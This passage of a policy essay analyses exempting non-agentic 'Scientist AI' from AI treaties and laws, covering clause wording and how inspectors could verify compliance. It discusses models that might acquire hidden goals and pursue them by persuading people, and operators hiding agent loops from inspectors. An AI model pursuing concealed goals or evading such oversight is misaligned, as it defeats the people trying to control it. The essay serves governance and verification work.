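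The Act's broadest provision bans "precursor" traits, meaning any characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The text lists six, and it would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any one of them, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The first trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

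Reason argues that the ban would cover AI already in use, and quotes the sponsors' announcement that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". The magazine opposes the bill, but its reading of the text is fair. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke of possible "medical breakthroughs". A small system with none of the six traits would stay legal, but a large one might not, even if its owner used it only for medicine.

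The table shows how the draft agreement and the Act would treat five systems. It assumes that none of them is superintelligent.

| System | Draft agreement (2025) | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| An agent already in use | Allowed | Banned if it has a precursor trait |
| A new agent trained with 10^23 operations | Needs approval and monitoring | Outside the pause, but banned if it has a precursor trait |
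| A new agent trained with 10^25 operations | Banned | Paused, then needs a charter, and banned if it has a precursor trait |
| A new Scientist AI trained with 10^21 operations | Allowed, unless the research rules forbid the work | Outside the pause, but banned if it has a precursor trait |
| A new Scientist AI trained with 10^25 operations | Banned | Paused, then needs a charter, and banned if it has a precursor trait |

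The draft agreement, Finke's paper and the Act are not known to contain an exemption for non-agentic AI. The draft agreement leaves some AI unrestricted, depending on how much computing power was used to train it and whether it already exists. Whether the Act covers a system depends mostly on what the system can do.

A good Scientist AI would have difficulty complying with the Act. One intended use of Scientist AI is to help researchers build smarter AI safely, which seems very close to the first precursor trait. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that someone could use it to design biological weapons. If it became as capable as they hope, it might count as superintelligent under the first definition, which does not mention goals or actions. The second definition comes closer to requiring agency, because a system that only answers questions might plan how to disempower humanity but could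 not carry out the plan.

### The case for an exemption

Supporters can point first to science and medicine. Bengio and colleagues think a Scientist AI could, without being an agent, propose hypotheses and design experiments for people or other machines to carry out. A ban that did not distinguish between agentic and non-agentic AI would rule this out. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up some beneficial AI.

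How much it would give up is uncertain. Existing AI would stay available under the draft agreement, and specialised systems could provide some of the medical benefits. An exemption for narrow AI, including agents, might therefore provide much of the benefit expected from exempting non-agentic AI. It would help less with research that draws on several sciences, where a general system should do better.

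A second argument, which Bengio and colleagues offer as a hope, is that governments would more readily accept limits on agents if they could still have many of the benefits of AI. Finke's analysis gives this some support, since governments that expect large gains from AI should care more about whether a restriction matches the real danger. Exempting harmless systems would help restrictions do so.

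But the reliable predictions that the exemption would allow would be much more useful to a health ministry than to an army that wants drones to act without an operator, or a company that wants to automate office work. The consent of such armies and companies matters most, because they have the strongest reasons to build agents.

The argument from safety research is better, because it addresses agents that already exist. Bengio and colleagues say a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks, or the agent may find ways around it. Under the draft agreement, agents trained with more than 10^24 operations could stay in use, but nobody could train a new Scientist AI from scratch on the same scale to check them. Better algorithms might make up the difference, but if they did not, the agreement would keep guardrails less capable than the agents they check.

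"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" also predicts that a Scientist AI would become more accurate and safer with more computing power, because it would come closer to the one correct answer. If so, a cap on computing power is the wrong limit for such a system. However, a more accurate predictor would also make a more capable agent if someone ran it in a loop that acted on its predictions.

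### The case against

One objection is that if agency comes in degrees, as Bengio and colleagues say, any boundary between agentic and non-agentic AI is somewhat arbitrary, and developers will build right up to it.

Osmond and Jego reject the premise. They describe agency as a difference in structure between a model that answers once and a model that reasons, acts, observes the result and continues in a loop. This would give lawyers a fairly clear test. On their account, a small, old model has a lot of agency if it runs in a loop and has permission to change a database, while a very advanced model that only writes text has none.

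The test would still leave agency a matter of degree. A loop can run twice or ten thousand times, and it can stop for a person's approval at every step or never. The test would also clear a system that worries Bengio and colleagues, a powerful model that acquired goals in training but can only talk to people. Such a model could still pursue its goals by persuading them. Lawyers who choose between the two accounts are therefore also deciding whether the danger lies in the model or in the software around it.

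A treaty that defined "agentic AI" carelessly could exempt many AI agents. Osmond and Jego report that the European Data Protection Supervisor applies the term only to systems that coordinate several smaller agents. The Supervisor meant only to describe the technology, but if a treaty used its description and exempted everything else, a single agent with access to email and a bank account would be exempt as "non-agentic".

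A more serious objection is that non-agentic AI, which would be exempt, is the main component of the agents that would be restricted. Suppose one company sells a service that predicts what a skilled engineer would do next, and another sells a program that carries out instructions. Each could reasonably claim the exemption, the first because its service only makes predictions and the second because its program has no intelligence, but a customer who combines the two products would have an agent.

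Supporters can reply that the law could apply to the combination, just as it can allow the sale of a chemical but ban making it into a bomb. This reply is good when the supplier runs the predictor on its own computers and can cut off a customer. It is weaker when the customer has a copy of the model, because the supplier may never learn what the customer built.

Demand for agents makes this worse. Bengio and colleagues argue that competition between companies and between countries favours more autonomous systems, and Osmond and Jego describe agents spreading through consumer products and professional work faster than regulation. Finke expects companies to work hard at satisfying any condition for relaxing the limits, whatever its original purpose. They would presumably do the same with the conditions for an exemption, and many would classify their products as "non-agentic" to escape a ban.

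A complete ban would face the same strong demand as an exemption, and would also forbid the safer product. But an exemption makes evasion easier to justify, because a company that adds one more automatic step to an exempt product can believe it is still following the rule, unlike a company that secretly trains a banned model.

Finally, a system without goals can still help people who want to do harm. Bengio and colleagues give biological weapons and propaganda written to sway elections as examples. This is more a reason to limit what an exemption covers than a reason not to have one. A government could exempt a predictor from its rules on agents and still apply its rules on weapons.

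### Is there a workable line?

In 1962 Senator Gore told the United Nations that there was no workable line between military and non-military uses of space. Opponents of special treatment for non-agentic AI could make a similar argument. A satellite photograph could help a weather forecaster or a bomber crew, and a prediction can inform a doctor or guide an AI agent's actions. In both cases, the military or agentic use may come after the equipment has been inspected.

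Whether a satellite photograph is military depends on who uses it and why, so an air force can put weather pictures to military use without any change to the satellite. An AI system's status as an agent depends at least partly on how people built it. An engineer could examine its training objective, its permission to use other programs and the loop that runs it. Turning a predictor into an agent also takes a definite step, which a law could prohibit.

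In another respect, AI is the harder case because a customer can turn a predictor into an agent with ordinary software and copy the result. In 1962, only two governments could launch a satellite, and nobody else could convert one in orbit to a different use.

The motives for denying the line between agentic and non-agentic AI are also more mixed. Gore was defending satellites his government already had. An AI company could make a similar argument to protect its agents, but so could someone who wants a strict ban and fears any exemption would weaken it.

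Even if there is no workable line, it does not follow that everything should be allowed, although Gore drew roughly that conclusion for space, within the limits of international law. Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by proposing a cap on computing power, which would restrict large new systems whether or not they are agents. Finke points out that a condition that is easy to verify tends to be a less accurate guide to the risk. A computing cap has that weakness, so it would stop a large Scientist AI along with the agents.

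## Wording an exemption for non-agentic AI so that it holds

If governments capped computing power, the developers of a large Scientist AI would need an exemption. Drafters could exempt a purpose, which is how both treaties use "peaceful", or describe the systems they want to exempt. The two clauses below are examples invented for this comparison.

The science clause exempts a purpose:

> Nothing in this agreement restricts an AI system that people develop or use for scientific purposes.

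The property clause describes a system:

> This agreement does not restrict an AI system that, together with all the software, tools and permissions connected to it, (a) only gives answers to people, (b) stops after each answer until a person asks another question, and (c) cannot operate equipment or change data in other systems.

### Five systems under the two clauses

| System | Science clause | Property clause |
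|---|---|---|
| A model that answers questions | Exempt if its owner can point to a scientific purpose | Exempt |
| The same model, called in a loop by other software | Exempt if its owner can point to a scientific purpose | Not exempt |
| A model that plans experiments, which people approve and carry out | Exempt | Exempt |
| A model that runs a laboratory | Exempt | Not exempt |
| A model that answers an army's questions about targets | Probably not exempt | Exempt |

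Suppose the laboratory system orders chemicals, mixes them with robot arms, reads the results and chooses the next experiment. It is plainly an agent with a scientific purpose, so the science clause exempts it on its ordinary meaning. The clause also doesn't distinguish a model that answers a question from the same model running in a loop. Because it covers systems that people "develop or use" for science, a company that sells an agent to marketing departments could claim the exemption once a chemistry department bought a copy.

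The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has a provision that resembles the science clause. It leaves research on particular applications, such as "scientific discovery", unrestricted, but only if the research does not advance general cognitive capabilities towards superintelligence. Without that condition, a laboratory could exempt almost any AI research by describing it as a contribution to science.

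The property clause handles the loop and the laboratory better, but its treatment of the experiment planner is less secure than the table suggests. The planner would lose the exemption if pressing "approve" started the robot arms, because it could then operate equipment. But it stays exempt if people do the work themselves, even when one scientist approves two hundred plans a day without reading them. An inspector can count the approvals but cannot easily tell how carefully the scientist read the plans.

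### Covering the deployed system

The Outer Space Treaty does not restrict military satellites because its peaceful-purposes clause does not apply in orbit. An AI agreement would have a similar gap if it covered models but not the software around them. The draft by Scher and colleagues nearly has this gap. Its caps apply to training, and its definition of the methods used to create leading models excludes those that do not change a trained model, such as prompting. A company that ran an existing model in a loop would not be training anything, so the caps would not apply.

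Osmond and Jego find the same problem in existing rules. The G7 governments' principles single out "the most advanced foundation models", although agency comes from the loop and tools that a developer adds. The European Union's AI Act distinguishes the "provider" who develops a system from the "deployer" who uses it. Osmond and Jego think the Act doesn't make clear who is responsible for what the resulting system does if a deployer builds a loop around a freely available model and connects it to a live database.

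That is why the property clause includes "all the software, tools and permissions connected to it". But a deployed system has no clear boundary. A company could pay clerks to copy the model's answers into a terminal and press "continue", and the software alone would still pass the test. If the clause counted the clerks as part of the system, it might also have to count hospital doctors who usually follow a model's advice. A workable compromise might be to count a person as a check on the model only if they have the authority and time to refuse, though deciding this would require some of the judgment that a property test is supposed to avoid.

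The wider scope also creates a problem for suppliers, who cannot promise that a customer will never build a loop. The exemption should therefore belong to whoever operates the combined system and end when that operator changes the system. An exemption that instead excluded any model someone could easily turn into an agent would cover almost nothing, because ordinary software can turn a good predictor into an agent. Sanders and Casar use similar wording when they define superintelligence to include a system that "can easily be modified" to reach human-level capabilities.

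### Properties or purposes

Arms control treaties use both kinds of criterion. The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, bans lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. A government accused of breaking it can reply that its laser was designed for something else. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, so neither government had to argue about what a test was for. Scher and colleagues prefer numerical limits partly to avoid disputes over the meaning of words.

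Purpose is an especially awkward test to apply to agents. Osmond and Jego criticise the AI Act for relying on a system's "intended purpose", because an agent works out its steps as it goes, so its developer cannot foresee them all. They overstate this a little, since a developer who gives an agent access to a bank account can foresee payments. But that example also supports their main recommendation, to regulate engineering decisions that an auditor can check: the model's instructions, its permissions, the barriers around it and the code that runs the agent's loop.

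Observable properties may not be the dangerous ones. Scher and colleagues would rather limit AI by what it can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they limit computing power instead. The property clause has a similar weakness, because a model that acquired goals in training and pursued them by persuading the people it talks to would meet all three conditions.

A fourth condition could deal with part of this by requiring that the developer trained the model only to give accurate probabilities. But it would narrow the exemption considerably. Companies usually train chatbots to give answers that people rate highly, so the ordinary question-answering model in the table would no longer qualify. A drafter who fears persuasive models should include the condition anyway, but one who mainly fears systems that act without permission could leave it out.

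### An open ban and a closed exemption

The Antarctic Treaty bans all military measures and lists only examples of them. An AI rule worded the same way would restrict any system that pursues a goal over several steps, "such as" one that writes and runs its own code or manages a bank account. The exemption, by contrast, should give a complete list of conditions, so that a new product is restricted until somebody shows that it meets them all.

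A general term of this sort is different from a vague one. "Vehicle" is general because it covers cars, lorries and machines not yet invented, but people rarely disagree about what counts as one. A word like "large" is vague because people disagree about where it begins. General terms tend to remain useful as technology changes. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans poisonous gases and similar materials in war, and governments could apply it to nerve agents invented later. The much longer Chemical Weapons Convention lists particular chemicals for declaration and inspection. Its lists omitted the Soviet novichok nerve agents, and adding them required a formal change that Russia had to accept.

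Scher and colleagues choose a general definition of AI because, they warn, researchers might get around a ban on machine learning alone by developing other methods. They admit that their definition may be too broad and needs refining so that it does not cover spellcheckers. Breadth matters more when the penalties are severe. Under a law like the Sanders and Casar bill, which provides for prison terms, a programmer should be able to find out in advance whether a project is legal. An open ban is much fairer if an official body has to answer that question promptly.

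### Tools that an exempt system may use

Suppose a doctor asks whether two drugs interact, and the model searches three medical databases and runs a statistics program before replying. Its search requests go to a computer, not a person, so the model fails condition (a) of the property clause. Applied strictly, that condition would limit the exemption to models that never look anything up.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a general dilemma for governments that want to limit a weapon without losing the civilian uses of the same technology. The Antarctic Treaty deals with this dilemma partly by requiring advance notice of military equipment, and the Outer Space Treaty by permitting only the equipment that peaceful exploration needs.

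An AI exemption could do both. The operator would register each tool and its use, show that the use required the tool, and keep to that use. The model in the doctor's example could then search the named databases but not send email. If the operator connected an unregistered tool, the system would count as an agent, whatever the operator intended. Scher and colleagues use a similar presumption for training. Under their agreement, a developer who exceeds the limits without authorisation is presumed to have been aiming for superintelligence, so nobody has to prove intent.

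The Soviet objection of 1966 still applies, because a stated use can be a pretext. Registration also brings back a purpose test, which the property clause was meant to avoid. The test is less dangerous here than in the science clause, because the stated use can only narrow what a system may do. A registered tool must still only read or calculate, without changing anything elsewhere. That limit needs some care to define, since a web request can submit a form as well as fetch a page.

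### Settling the definition before signature

Governments left "peaceful" undefined in the Outer Space Treaty and again in the Moon Agreement of 1979. By then both superpowers had large military satellite programmes, and a strict definition would have been awkward for them. The Antarctic Treaty's drafters settled the matter early enough that a strict ban required little change from the armed forces, since those already working there could go on supporting research.

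Drafters of an AI agreement are already late by that standard, because companies sell agents now. Waiting would probably make things worse, because more governments and businesses would depend on products near the boundary.

Drafters could start from the definition that Osmond and Jego assembled from the documents of six developers. It describes an agentic system as one that pursues goals by planning and carrying out actions over several steps, using tools, with "minimal human intervention". That part is sensible, but the definition also requires the system to operate "within prescribed instructions and guardrails". Read literally, this means that an agent that ignored its instructions would not be agentic. A treaty should leave those words out because they describe how developers hope their products will behave, and a restriction on agents matters most when agents don't behave that way.

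Negotiators should define the main test before governments sign, because governments that sign while disagreeing about it will probably still disagree after they have built systems that depend on their own reading of it. Negotiators may reply that they cannot define a technology that is still changing, but that only justifies leaving some details until later, such as which programs count as tools that only read.

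### A body that interprets the words

Neither treaty created an institution that could rule on what "peaceful" meant without the consent of the state concerned. Some other agreements do delegate disputes to an international body. *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy* (2016) reports that the political scientist Barbara Koremenos found less precise agreements more likely to do this, based on agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. Precise wording and a body to interpret it are therefore partly substitutes. An exemption that will need to cover new products should probably have some of each.

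The draft by Scher and colleagues gives this job to a technical body. One of its divisions would answer researchers' questions about which work is restricted. The body's director-general could immediately change the computing limits or the boundaries of restricted research if delay would be a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless an executive council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto.

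If one party suspected another of a breach, the accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then decide whether there had been a violation. But its decisions require consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. If the dispute were over whether an American company's product is "non-agentic", this would be little better than letting the US government decide.

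The technical body could also authorise exemptions, even for training above the main cap. The draft's examples are safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A Scientist AI that checked other systems might qualify as a safety evaluation. Self-driving cars are agents, though, so these exemptions depend on what officials consider safe, not on whether a system is agentic.

A stronger interpreter would leave governments with less control. Finke notes that governments might disagree with an expert council about which risks matter or how cautious to be, and might refuse to join an agreement that bound them to its judgment. One compromise would let experts decide whether a particular system meets the conditions, but let only governments change the conditions. A government that disliked a ruling could then propose an amendment, but could not override the ruling by announcing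 a different reading.

### Why silence should not count

American officials defined "peaceful" as "non-aggressive" without asking other governments to agree. Persoz notes that they gave this definition only in specialised meetings and that it is unclear how many of their allies knew of it. Lawyers have since argued about what other states' silence meant. An AI agreement could avoid much of that argument by stating that neither a party's statements or conduct nor other parties' failure to object can change the exemption.

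The International Law Commission accepts silence as evidence of agreement only when circumstances call for a reaction. A clause of this kind would establish that the circumstances don't call for one, so a small country without AI specialists would not be taken to agree if it failed to answer a technical announcement from a larger country. The parties could still change the exemption later if they all clearly agreed.

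The rule would not stop a government from acting on its own interpretation. Japan loosened its ban on military uses of space over more than twenty years through its own official interpretations, which did not depend on other countries staying silent. An AI agreement should therefore require governments to submit any new interpretation of the exemption to the interpreting body, and require the body to rule on it by a deadline. Otherwise a company could sell a product that may not qualify for years, and by the time anyone objected, too many customers might rely on it for the objection to succeed.

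### Scheduled review

Governments have never formally amended the Outer Space Treaty, although Article XV allows it. An AI exemption could become outdated quickly if it were updated only when someone proposed an amendment. Scher and colleagues propose a review conference every three years, compared with every five under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and suggest that even three may be too long.

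The outcome when a review ends without agreement matters more than how often reviews happen. If the whole agreement expired, agents would become unrestricted. Finke warns that developers who expect a limit to lapse will use the remaining time to prepare, and that the expiry date will attract lobbying. If everything stayed in force, an exemption that had proved too wide would survive because its beneficiaries could block any change.

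A safer exemption would expire unless the parties renewed it, while the restriction on agents continued. Companies that wanted the exemption would then have to show at each review that it had stayed narrow. But the expiry date would discourage investment, because few companies would spend heavily on a Scientist AI that might lose its legal protection in three years. Letting developers keep using systems that qualified when trained would reduce that problem, provided nobody had since turned them into agents.

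### "Non-agentic" does not mean "peaceful"

Better wording of "non-agentic" cannot solve the problem the targeting model raises, because the property clause tests how a system works rather than what people do with it. An officer asks the model which bridge an enemy convoy will probably use, the model gives probabilities, and the officer decides whether to bomb the bridge. The model has no goal and takes no action, so it passes the clause. A laboratory agent that develops a vaccine fails it, although its work is peaceful.

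An exemption limited to non-agentic AI used peacefully needs two separate conditions. The phrase "non-agentic AI for peaceful purposes" would be weak, because governments have called military satellites peaceful for decades, and an army could argue that choosing targets for a lawful war of self-defence is peaceful too. A better exemption would follow the Antarctic Treaty and exclude any military use, such as choosing targets, guiding weapons or planning operations. It could still permit stated uses, such as reading scans in a military hospital.

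Even this would only remove the exemption. The draft by Scher and colleagues leaves small training runs unrestricted, so an army could build a small targeting model without an exemption. Stopping armies from using such models at all would require a separate prohibition, which would be a much larger undertaking than an exemption for safe AI.

Governments whose armed forces already use AI might also refuse to sign an agreement that includes the military condition, just as the superpowers kept orbit out of the peaceful-purposes clause. Their agents may also be the ones that most need restricting, so a drafter mainly worried about losing control of AI might leave the condition out. The agreement should then acknowledge the omission and state that the exemption does not make lawful anything that other rules forbid. This would largely answer the complaint India made about orbit in 1966, that an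 omission can look like permission.

If the drafter keeps both conditions, they belong in separate articles with separate definitions. Governments will be under strong pressure to loosen the military condition, and a dispute about it should not affect the meaning of "non-agentic".

### The case for leaving it vague

The best argument for vagueness is that precise terms may prevent any agreement. If the negotiators of the Outer Space Treaty had insisted on defining "peaceful", they might have lost the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, which was probably worth more than a clear rule about soldiers on the Moon.

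Ambiguous exceptions can also be useful. *Exploiting Treaty Ambiguity* (Park and Konken, 2022) examines the public-health exceptions in TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's intellectual property agreement. The agreement's deliberately ambiguous terms leave governments "room to maneuver". A government facing an epidemic can obtain cheaper medicines without waiting for other countries to agree that its emergency is serious enough.

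Two Brookings Institution scholars, Amy Nelson and Michael O'Hanlon, have proposed "disciplined ambiguity" for nuclear arms control now that the New START treaty is defunct. According to Hvylya's *Disciplined Ambiguity Replaces Binding Treaties in New Nuclear Arms Control Proposal*, they would replace binding limits on warheads with political benchmarks, data exchanges and public statements. This could suit governments that will not accept a treaty. But the two sides know what a warhead is, and the ambiguity concerns how many each has, whereas governments disagree about what counts as an AI agent.

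Research on environmental treaties gives vague wording mixed support. *Agree to Disagree?* (2020) uses a mathematical model to attribute vague wording to differences in governments' ability to keep their promises, and finds that vaguer terms are sometimes needed to bring more countries in. But it also finds that vagueness reduces countries' incentive to ratify, and that vague agreements, once ratified, are likely to be less binding and associated with higher carbon dioxide emissions. If that holds for AI, a drafter could weaken the exemption with vague wording to attract signatures and still not get them.

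The effect of vague wording is hard to measure because negotiators tend to use it on the most controversial subjects, where compliance would be poor anyway. *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (Linos and Pegram 2016) avoids this problem by studying an agreement in which states had almost no chance to dilute the wording. Linos concludes that firm standards can change what governments do even when they are not binding, while governments may neglect tasks described in flexible terms. This is fairly good evidence for precision, though it concerns tasks that governments must carry out, not activities they may claim are exempt.

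*Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy*, however, cites James Morrow's finding, from a study of prisoner-of-war agreements, that legal clarity had no statistically discernible effect when both sides had ratified the treaty. Perhaps governments that accept an obligation mostly know what it requires. They seem less likely to know what "non-agentic" covers, because the word has no settled meaning in law.

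Precise terms can also lead governments to leave a treaty, because a clear limit makes a breach obvious and the other side may then feel obliged to respond. In 2019, the United States left a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, citing Russian violations. A vaguer treaty might have let both governments claim to be complying and keep talking. Scher and colleagues would discourage departures by requiring twelve months' notice and the removal or disabling of large groups of AI chips. Those exit conditions could also discourage governments from joining, especially if they feared that a precise definition would soon be out of date.

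Vagueness does much more harm in an exemption than in a ban. A company that wants to sell an agent can claim a vague exemption and leave others to prove that the product does not qualify, whereas a vague ban may lead a cautious company to stay well away from the boundary. Drafters who need vague language to reach agreement should therefore use it for the agreement's general aims, or for commitments to share the benefits of AI, and keep the conditions of the exemption precise.

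If they cannot agree on those conditions, they could sign the treaty without a general exemption and let the technical body approve individual systems, as Scher and colleagues allow. That would be slower, and some useful systems would never be built. But each approval would cover a system that officials had examined, and a later government could refuse the next application without reinterpreting the treaty.

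## Verifying an exemption for non-agentic AI

An operator could connect an exempt system to new software the day after an official approves it, so other governments would need a way to check that it still met the conditions. To apply the property clause, an inspector would have to establish which model is running, what software surrounds it, which tools it can reach, and whether its answers lead to actions without a person deciding to take them.

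Proving that the model itself is safe would be only part of verifying an exemption. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) prove in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to give a Scientist AI a dangerous predictor. But they acknowledge that someone could still use the predictor as part of an agent. It is also not yet possible to certify the whole system mathematically from its parts. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) gives a first theorem ruling out agency in a combined system under particular conditions, and leaves a fuller theory to future work.

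### Which model is running

The operator would first declare which model it runs, and inspectors could then test the declaration by replaying some of the model's answers. A language model chooses its words partly at random, but the random choices depend on a starting number, the seed. An inspector who runs the declared model on the same question with the same seed should get nearly the same text. *DiFR* (2025) uses this to detect when a provider has secretly run a cheaper version of a model, with its numbers rounded off. The detection is almost perfect within 300 tokens (word fragments) of output.

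The match is not exact. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which one model, set to always pick the most likely word, still gave 80 different outputs to the same prompt over 1,000 runs. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) found that reproducibility varied by a factor of 5.8 across nine models, so inspectors would need a different tolerance for each.

Alternatively, the chip could sign a report of what it is running. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect that states could eventually rely on such chip features, or on devices attached to the chips. They think a determined state could probably get around both for now.

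If the exemption also required developers to train the model only for accuracy, inspectors would need the training records, because they cannot determine the training objective from a finished model. They would also have to make sure that nobody secretly trained the model further.

Methods for detecting hidden training are more developed. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current that one AI chip drew over 23.4 hours and built a detector using only recordings of permitted work. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary question-answering, typically within three seconds. However, a little training mixed into the reference recordings could make the detector ineffective without setting off an alarm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter outside the chips catches most hidden training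 within a day. The best disguise escaped detection about one time in seven and required 93% more computation.

Both studies try to detect whether a model is being trained, not whether it is an agent. A chip does much the same work whether the model is answering a doctor or a program that will act on the answer, so electrical measurements probably cannot distinguish an exempt system from an agent.

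### The software around the model

A loop that turns a predictor into an agent may take only a few dozen lines of code, and a competent programmer who read them would usually recognise it. Bengio and colleagues propose making this easier by putting any agency a system needs into explicit code that others can audit. It is harder to confirm that the code an inspector reads is the code that runs. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a check that compares the model, its tools and its standing instructions with the approved versions, and blocks the request if anything differs. So far the check exists only in simulation, and it does not examine the computer the system runs on.

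Observing a program's behaviour is a poor substitute for inspecting the program itself. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, tried to find unapproved AI agents on office computers. They argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that is not AI. Two detection rules based on behaviour alone flagged every twin as an agent. Their own detector, which also identifies the service a program contacts, flagged none of the twins, and in most runs it found every agent. The trial was small, with 24 test programs on one workstation.

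An exemption would present a harder version of this problem. The exempt system and the agent might both call the same model, so an inspector could not tell them apart by identifying the model. The inspector would have to know what happened after each answer.

Inspectors could also give the system a multi-step task on site and see whether it stops after the first answer. They should test the system as people use it, with its software and tools connected. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues, on evidence it calls preliminary, that the answers a model gives on its own do not reliably predict how it behaves inside an agent.

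### The tools it can reach

A register of approved tools helps only if inspectors can tell when an operator adds a tool. Zhou notes that checking a program's code misses this, because an agent can acquire new tools while its code stays the same. Zhou proposes giving each system a certificate containing a fingerprint of its model and complete tool list. If the list changed, the certificate would stop working until a responsible person or organisation approved the change. In Zhou's trials, with chains of 5 to 20 agents, checking the certificates added almost no delay.

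*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) suggests a simpler method for systems whose tools do not change after startup. The chip's signed report could cover the whole list of tools and guarantee that the system has no others during that session. This would suit an exempt system, which should have few tools and rarely need new ones. The signature would not show that each listed tool only reads or calculates, so somebody would still have to establish that.

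### Whether a person decides

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, observes that showing what a system did requires a record of its operation, because its settings show only what it could do. In Zhao's invented example, a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. For one email, the agent's log contains a click in its own chat window, and the mail server confirms delivery, but the separate server that issues approvals has none for that email. If that server's records are complete, the email breached the firm's policy, whatever the agent's log contains.

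An inspector could check an exempt system in the same way, by comparing records that different machines keep. Suppose a laboratory has a model that is meant only to recommend experiments, and robot arms that keep their own log. If the arms repeatedly moved within a second of the model's answers and nobody had approved the movements, the model was running the laboratory. The inspector needs the second record because, as Zhao warns, a signature on a log cannot reveal an event that the log left out.

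Detailed records seem technically possible. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes supercomputer software that every second produces a signed record of the files an agent opens, the programs it starts and its network connections.

No log shows whether the person who clicked "approve" understood the request. The scientist who approves two hundred plans a day would pass every test above. Colleagues would probably know whether the scientist understood the plans, so interviews and whistleblower protection are useful. Baker and colleagues consider these methods relatively simple and ready to use, but uncertain in their effectiveness, which depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal they are. A small deployment might involve only two or three people, leaving few who could report a breach.

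### Three kinds of access

How much of this an inspector could learn depends on the right of access. The Antarctic Treaty, the Outer Space Treaty and the 1972 missile agreements offer three models for that right.

| Access | What it would show about agency | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Any party, at any time (Antarctica) | Code, tools and logs as the inspectors find them, and what staff tell them | A loop that the operator removes before they reach the computer |
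| Reciprocal visits with notice (celestial bodies) | Permanent connections to equipment, and records that the host cannot alter | Anything the host can change before the visit |
| Watching from outside (national technical means) | Where large data centres are, and perhaps a little about how people use them | Most of the difference between an agent and an exempt system |

The Antarctic model would reveal the most, provided the right to enter a building included the right to read code and logs. But Antarctic inspectors usually announce their visits, and an operator could remove a loop in seconds. Scher and colleagues would therefore go further, at first giving inspectors continuous access to the chips at monitored sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that most of the technical methods they surveyed need years of development,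 but physical access can often take their place.

Reciprocal visits would raise the same questions that were left unsettled in 1966. A country with no large data centres might have no right to visit anyone else's, although its people might face the same risks from a badly run system. The notice period would matter less if the host could not alter its records, because an inspector who arrived three weeks late could still find out what the system had been doing.

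Observation from outside worked tolerably well for missiles because launchers are recognisable by sight. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals for AI agreements, concludes that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 leading AI chips. But a data centre that houses an exempt predictor looks the same from above as one that runs agents. The disputed antennas in Antarctica present a similar problem, because their appearance does not show who uses the data.

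Network traffic reveals more, even when encryption hides the content. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded 3,114 runs by AI agents and tested whether the size and timing of messages revealed the task. The best method identified which of five kinds of task an agent was doing 73% of the time. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) reports about 85% accuracy for teams of agents, where guessing would score 10%. Both studies used traffic already known to come from agents, so the results do not show that an outsider could tell an agent from a busy office of people asking questions. An observer would also need access to the network, which a satellite does not provide.

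### The odds of catching a breach

Suppose inspectors visit a share *s* of sites each year, chosen at random, and a visit to a site in breach detects the breach with probability *d*. The chance of catching a particular offender in one year is *s* × *d*, so it escapes that year with probability 1 − *sd*. If the visits are independent, it escapes for *t* years with probability (1 − *sd*)^*t*. The chance of detection within *t* years is therefore:

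1 − (1 − *sd*)^*t*

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same formula to company audits. An auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 controls each year, and spots a fault in a checked control 80% of the time, has a 69% chance of finding a particular fault within three years.

The table assumes that inspectors visit one site in five each year (*s* = 0.2) and that the breach continues throughout. The values of *d* are illustrative rather than measured.

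| Breach and type of visit | *d* | Within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arms permanently wired to the model | 0.9 | 18% | 63% | 86% |
| A loop that runs now and then, surprise visit | 0.3 | 6% | 27% | 46% |
| A loop the operator can remove, visit with notice | 0.1 | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| The same loop and notice, with lasting records | 0.7 | 14% | 53% | 78% |

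Disconnecting the robot arms would take time and tools and might leave traces, so *d* is high. It falls to 0.3 for the loop that runs only occasionally, because inspectors may arrive while it is off. Canale and Soulis similarly found, on a much smaller scale, that about one scan in three detected an agent that ran intermittently. If the operator had notice of the inspection, inspectors would catch the violation only if the operator was careless.

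More visits would not make up for this. If inspectors visited every site every year but had only a 10% chance of detecting the loop each time, they would have a 41% chance of detecting it within five years, which is lower than if they visited one site in five with good records.

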